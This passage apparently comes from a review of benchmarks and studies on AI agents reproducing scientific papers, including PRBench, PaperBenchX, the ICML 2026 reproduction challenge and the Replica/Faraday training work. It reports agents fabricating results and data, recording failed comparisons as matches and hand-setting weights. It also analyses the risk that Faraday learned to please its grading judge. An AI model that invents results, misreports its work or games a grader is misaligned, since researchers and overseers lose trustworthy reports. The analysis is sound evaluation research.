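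The advantage of the structured folders over the PDF and repository grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to hard tasks depending on settings that PDFs seldom give. One of the largest gains, on a reinforcement-learning paper, also came from a change of software library. The agent with the PDF and repository struggled to run the authors' software and made only three training attempts before its budget ran out. The agent with the folders rewrote the code for a different library, used far less GPU memory and trained 17 models. Overall, the folders won on eight papers, tied on five and lost on two. In one of the losses, the agent had invented its results.

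### The same drop in other sciences

Agents also lose most of their marks late in the process when they reproduce physics papers. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 papers from 11 areas of physics and asked them to write the simulations from scratch. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, so wrong published numbers could not explain an agent's failure.

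The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. Its overall score was 34% because data accuracy counts for 60% of the total. A run counts as complete only if it scores above 90% on every measure, and none of the six agents completed a task. All six date from early 2026 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better.

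Many of the errors were small and silent. In one task, the agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, and the program returned no usable numbers. In another, it correctly described the equations for an electron leaving an atom, but then reversed a condition in the code and excluded the main way this happens. In a third, the agent replaced a full set of nuclear equations with a simpler one. The total energies were reasonably accurate, but the single-particle energies were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, far outside the tolerance of 0.5 MeV.

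Qiu and colleagues report that agents almost never traced a strange result to its cause, and some invented data instead. In one case, the agent wrote most of a simulation, then drew the figures from a formula with constants it had typed in.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows the same pattern with stronger models. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics. The agent gets the paper and the specialist software, and submits a script. The graders rerun the script from scratch and score only what it produces. Experts completed every task beforehand, so all are possible.

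GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59.1%. It fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks (scoring above 90% on the rubric). On 71 tasks, no agent scored above 90%. Astra averaged 72.7% for modelling (setting up the right physical system), 69.4% for execution and 52.8% for validation, which covers the analysis and whether the output supports the paper's claim. On one optics task, it received full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation.

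The averages over all ten agents follow a similar pattern, at 62.7%, 61.8% and 42.9%, with a drop of only 0.9 points between modelling and execution. On PaperBench in 2025, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 35% of the code checks but under 2% of the execution checks. Some of this change must come from the benchmarks, since PaperBenchX supplies installed software and a starter script. But the best agents no longer seem to lose most of their marks on installing software and running code.

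Of the 304 attempts in which the agent scored at least 80% on both of the first two stages, modelling and execution, only 53 were full reproductions.

Agents that took more turns did not score higher. Claude Fable 5 averaged 112 turns and Astra 349, but they scored within about a point of each other. Across the ten agents, turns and score had a slightly negative correlation (−0.14). These figures compare different models, so they don't show how any one model would score with more time.

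## Reproducing papers at scale and training agents for it, summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, three projects published results that look much better than those from RECLAIM, where no agent scored above 41% on any tier. Participants in a public challenge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of more than 2,000 papers. Agents following a workflow from Purdue University matched all 158 of their targets, and a small model trained for reproduction outscored two leading commercial agents. Each project defined success differently, which explains much of the gap with RECLAIM.

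### 2,226 papers in 19 days

From July 15 to August 2, 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints, ran the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge. Anyone could pick a paper from that year's ICML conference, point a coding agent at it and publish the outcome. As Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants filed 6,816 records covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. By comparison, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers. (The claim total works out at 16 per paper, although the leading participants' records averaged five or six. It may count a claim again for each team that tested it, or include papers nobody attempted.)

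Participants published their work as *logbooks*, web pages with a fixed layout. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, assigns each major claim its own page, where software automatically records the commands, their output and how long they took. A summary at the front compares the scale and cost of the attempt with those of a full reproduction, and a bundle at the end holds the scripts and results for anyone who wants to repeat the work. A logbook for the leaf paper might have one page for the 91.4% accuracy and another for the claim that the network beats a simpler classifier. If a paper had no released code, the agent still had to try to write its own.

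An automated judge then gave each claim a verdict. Under Hugging Face's published rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a reproduction at toy scale earned one, and anything else earned nothing. An agent could therefore do well by showing that a paper was wrong, which CORE-Bench never rewards. If a paper relied on a commercial model that was not its own contribution, participants could use a similar open model and still get full marks, as long as they documented the change.

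The table shows the results for the 2,226 papers. The groups overlap.

| Outcome | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

### From 12% to 51% with the same logbooks

The first two rows come from the same logbooks and differ only in how many of a paper's claims must be verified. Together they put bounds on the share of claims that agents could reproduce, though neither row measures it directly. If every paper had five claims, 12% of papers would have all five verified and another 39% would have one to four verified, so the average share of claims verified per paper would be between 20% and 43%.

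The reproduction rate depends as much on the starting data as on the threshold for success. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 human teams that tried to reproduce 64 psychology articles. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from each article's final dataset, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Counting partial reproductions as successes raises these figures to 91.0% and 62.7%.

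Even with an agreed definition, the challenge's figures would not be success rates for agents, because participants chose their own papers. The scoring encouraged them to choose papers that were quick to check, since a claim that took ten minutes earned as many points as one that needed a week of training. In a reply to a forum post by ProCreations, the runner-up, someone rebuilt the rankings from the public verdict files. The top two participants each filed more than 350 logbooks, or about 19 a day. The judge marked 91% of the leader's claims and 83% of ProCreations' as verified.

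Most papers also received several attempts, with an average of three logbooks each. Participants used different agents and could help them, and one prize was for the best reproduction with a human in the loop. The 51% is therefore closer to a pass@k score across many people and agents than to a score from single unaided attempts, as in RECLAIM.

Small experiments had the opposite effect on the figures. Hugging Face offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 participants, and all the places were taken by July 17. The average experiment in RECLAIM's Retrain tier needs about 12 H100-hours, which $20 would probably not cover. In one very small submission, titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant substituted ten maths problems for a paper's experiments and expected two toy-scale results and no verified claims. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing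 artifacts and limited-scale tests, so some of those claims might have held up with more computing.

### Opposite verdicts on the same claim

The reply to ProCreations also counted 405 cases, across 240 papers, in which the same claim was judged verified in one logbook and falsified in another. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, judged every logbook, so the conflicts can't be due to different judges. Of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, 142 were of claims that the judge had marked as verified in someone else's logbook.

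One of these conflicts was about a corollary stated for parameter values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested exactly 2/3 with networks of 60 different widths, found that the corollary failed there, and got a verdict of "falsified". Another participant's agent tested four smaller values at three widths. It also saw a miss at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence, and its verdict was "verified". The judge was grading the evidence in each logbook, and each logbook's evidence supported its conclusion. But a corollary that fails at any value in its stated range is false as stated.

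People checked only some of the verdicts. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, the organisers will review the winners' logbooks before confirming final places, so most of the 6,816 logbooks have only an automated verdict. Abid reports that some claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong on review. The 23% of papers with a falsified or contested claim is therefore not an estimate of how many ICML papers contain errors.

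Some of the errors were real, though, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts the same length. In other cases, counterexamples appeared only in runs longer than the original experiments. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. Abid concludes that agents can help with the growing number of publications, but that people still need to look for flawed assumptions and interpret what happens over long runs.

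### How 158 out of 158 targets matched

The second project let the agent decide what to reproduce. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) introduces Paper-replication, a set of instructions and checking scripts for existing coding agents. It is meant to stop an agent from declaring success after reproducing only part of a paper, or from presenting a copied figure as its own result.

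The agent gets the paper's LaTeX source and any public data, but not the authors' code. It first lists the paper's computational claims as targets and writes a rule for accepting each one. A target counts as matched only when the agent has recorded five things. For the leaf paper's 91.4%, these would be the accuracy the agent measured; the log of the run; a record linking that accuracy to the code, settings, seed and relevant passages of the paper; a comparison under the acceptance rule; and the place where the result appears in the final report.

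Scripts check these records and compare file fingerprints to catch direct copies of the paper's figures. The agent can mark its work complete only if all the checks pass, every target is matched and the report exists as a PDF. If it stops early, it receives prepared prompts to continue, from a queue of up to ten.

Hans and Bilionis ran this workflow three times on each of four papers, using GPT-5.4 in Codex. All 12 runs finished with every target matched, 158 in total. The scripts mark a run complete only if every target matches, so the completion of all 12 runs is more informative than the 100% match rate.

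Agents had done much worse at writing physics simulations from papers in PRBench, where a slightly older OpenAI model in the same scaffold completed none of the 30 tasks. The choice of papers probably explains much of the difference. Two of the four papers, from 2017, introduced physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn to satisfy a physical equation as well as fit data. A third, from 2016, introduced SINDy, a way to find a system's equations from measurements. GPT-5.4's training data probably included many explanations and implementations of these methods. Bilionis co-wrote the fourth paper, on PIFT, a method for inferring physical fields. The SINDy and PIFT experiments needed only a laptop, and for the PINN experiments the agent could use a cluster with eight H100s per machine.

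The agent's control over its own targets also affects whether a reproduction counts as a success. One SINDy example models the flow behind a cylinder, but the paper's materials don't include the simulation data needed to check its coefficients. The agent instead aimed to reproduce the form of the equations and the shape of the trajectories, and it succeeded. A benchmark that had fixed the printed coefficients as the target, as RECLAIM fixes one result per paper, might well have recorded a failure. The agent can also leave out a claim if it records why the claim is out of scope.

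To test the numbers more strictly, Hans and Bilionis picked 13 numerical results and applied the same thresholds to all three runs, whatever rule the agent had chosen. Of the 39 comparisons, 37 passed. The agent had recorded both failures as matches, although one had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and the other 16.4% against 10%. The 95% pass rate suggests that lax acceptance rules did little to inflate these results. However, the 13 results are only some of those the agents counted, and some of the thresholds are generous. For example, the second PINN paper reports coefficient errors below 5% on clean data, but the threshold applied to it is 10%.

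### What changed from run to run

The repeated runs had the same completion result but differed in most other respects. In the table, a replaced execution is one whose output the agent later discarded in favour of a corrected version.

| Paper | Targets in each run | Claims with the same type of rule in all runs | Typical hours per run | Replaced executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIFT | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 | 2.2 | 3 |
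| PINN, part 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 | 5.0 | 11 |
| PINN, part 2 | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 | 6.9 | 10 |
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 | 1.9 | 1 |

In one PIFT run, the agent counted each panel of a composite figure as a separate target, so it matched 25 targets where the other two runs matched eight. The total of 158 depends on such choices. For more than half of the claims in the second PINN paper, the agent also accepted different kinds of evidence in different runs. It might treat a claim as a number to match in one run and as a pattern to reproduce in another.

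The numerical results varied most between runs. Hans and Bilionis measure each result's *headroom*, log₁₀(threshold / error), so a headroom of 1 means the error is ten times smaller than the threshold allows. For one coefficient in the second PINN paper, the three runs had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. With a 10% threshold, their headrooms are 0.14, 1.85 and 2.85, so all three pass, but the largest error is about 500 times the smallest. The PINN paper doesn't give its random seeds or sampled training points. These omissions may account for the spread, though the agent's other choices also varied.

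Hans and Bilionis did not run the same agent without their workflow, so the study doesn't show how much the workflow helped. GPT-5.4 might have done as well with an ordinary prompt.

### Replica: restoring a missing figure

The third project aimed to train an agent, which required far more tasks than people could write by hand. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks of work with a paper's authors. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, automated this work for *Replica*, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out and has to run experiments to recreate the figure.

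Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro locates the results figures in a paper so that software can remove them. People then inspect every task and drop the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the removed figure, so that the rubric covers the paper's claims rather than details such as axis ranges. The agent has one hour, internet access and a seventh of an H200 GPU. Many of the original experiments are far too large for that, so its instructions are to run the most faithful small version.

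A GPT-5.5 agent then acts as judge. It spends up to ten minutes with the original figure, the agent's code and a full log of the attempt, and it can run the code again. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five points:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
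- whether it followed its instructions without cheating

The task score is the average of the five. An agent can score well without matching any number in the paper, which for most papers would count as a failure under RECLAIM's rules.

To check the rubric judge, Falck and colleagues paid 19 PhD students and graduates to rank attempts at ten tasks, six attempts per task. They compared these rankings with those from the rubric judge and from a simpler judge that used the same prompt for every task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order.

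| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simple judge, two separate gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simple judge and people | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge agreed with people on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. People agreed with each other on only 65%, so no judge could have done much better. The team had picked the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. People sided with the rubric judge in 63% of the cases where the judges disagreed, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.109). The study provides strong evidence that the rubric judge is more consistent, but only weak evidence that it is closer to human opinion.

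### Training a 27B model to direct a larger one

Falck and colleagues trained the agent *Faraday*, a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. It can run commands itself or hand work to Codex with GPT-5.5, a model almost 200 times its size by one estimate. Faraday decides which experiments to run and whether to accept what Codex produces.

The training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and the judge scores them all. Each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the average of the other seven. If one attempt scores 0.70 and the others average 0.55, its advantage is 0.15, and training makes the steps in that attempt more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely. Faraday trained on 242 machine-learning tasks for about 650 rounds of 80 attempts each, or more than 50,000 attempts in all.

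Only some of the many steps in an hour-long attempt affect the result, so in the later stages the judge also divided credit among the steps, giving more weight to those that mattered. Each score was by then the mean of three gradings. When the team removed the step weights from a late stage of training, Faraday's scores collapsed after about 50 rounds.

Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on 68 tasks it had not trained on, drawn from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 60% of them, whereas three equally good agents would each lead on about a third. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Faraday also led on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

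Before training, the same Qwen model with the same access to Codex was the weakest agent in the comparison, so the improvement comes from the training, not the scaffold. One attempt to reproduce a 2002 paper, in which a recurrent network is trained to produce a regular rhythm, suggests what Faraday learned. When training failed, Codex tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and worked out a training procedure that succeeded. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the right output from the start, then picked the saved version that looked best. The team chose its examples from the tasks with Faraday's largest leads, so they don't show how often Faraday made this kind of correction.

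### When the same judge trains and grades

GPT-5.5 scored Faraday's attempts during training and also scored the final comparison. Faraday trained on tens of thousands of these scored attempts, while Claude and GPT-5.5 had no such training. Some of Faraday's lead could come from learning what GPT-5.5 scores highly instead of reproducing papers better.

Faraday could still have learned to suit the judge's preferences, even though it never saw the rubrics and was tested on new papers. Every rubric covers the same five points, so a habit that raises the judge's rating on one paper, such as writing a confident summary, would probably work on others. Training pushes the agent towards any consistent preference the judge has. The judge agrees with itself on 83% of pairs and with people on 60%, so it could easily have consistent preferences that people don't share.

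In one further test of the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 used the judge's feedback to make 24 rewrites of the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but the scores barely improved. If the judge had a weakness that a prompt could describe, this process would probably have found it. In a second test, 11 people ranked attempts by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which, and put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings. But Falck and colleagues had selected only attempts on which the judge already placed Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead of both rivals. The result shows that people usually agree with the judge's clearest verdicts in Faraday's favour, though not, as the team points out, that they would prefer Faraday on average. Blind rankings of randomly chosen attempts would be a better test, as would a benchmark with fixed numerical targets.

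A judge of this kind may also reward agreement with a false claim. To see whether Faraday could go beyond published results, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write two altered versions of each of ten tasks. One version kept the paper's claim but changed the data or setting, and the other changed the claim, usually to its opposite. For example, the original paper on Adam, a popular training method, shows that leaving out a certain correction can make training unstable, while the altered paper claims that the correction is unnecessary. The judge preferred Faraday's attempts to GPT-5.5's on 19 of the 20 versions, including at least nine of the ten with a changed claim.

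Two of the five scores depend on whether the agent's results resemble the figure and support the claim, so an agent that ran the Adam experiment properly and found the original effect would probably lose marks on both. Faraday may have scored higher because it ran better experiments, or because it found settings in which the altered claim looked true. The team never compared the judge with people on these tasks. In Replica itself, the team limited the problem by choosing well-known papers whose results probably hold. It says a larger set would need judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that test for this and report it honestly.
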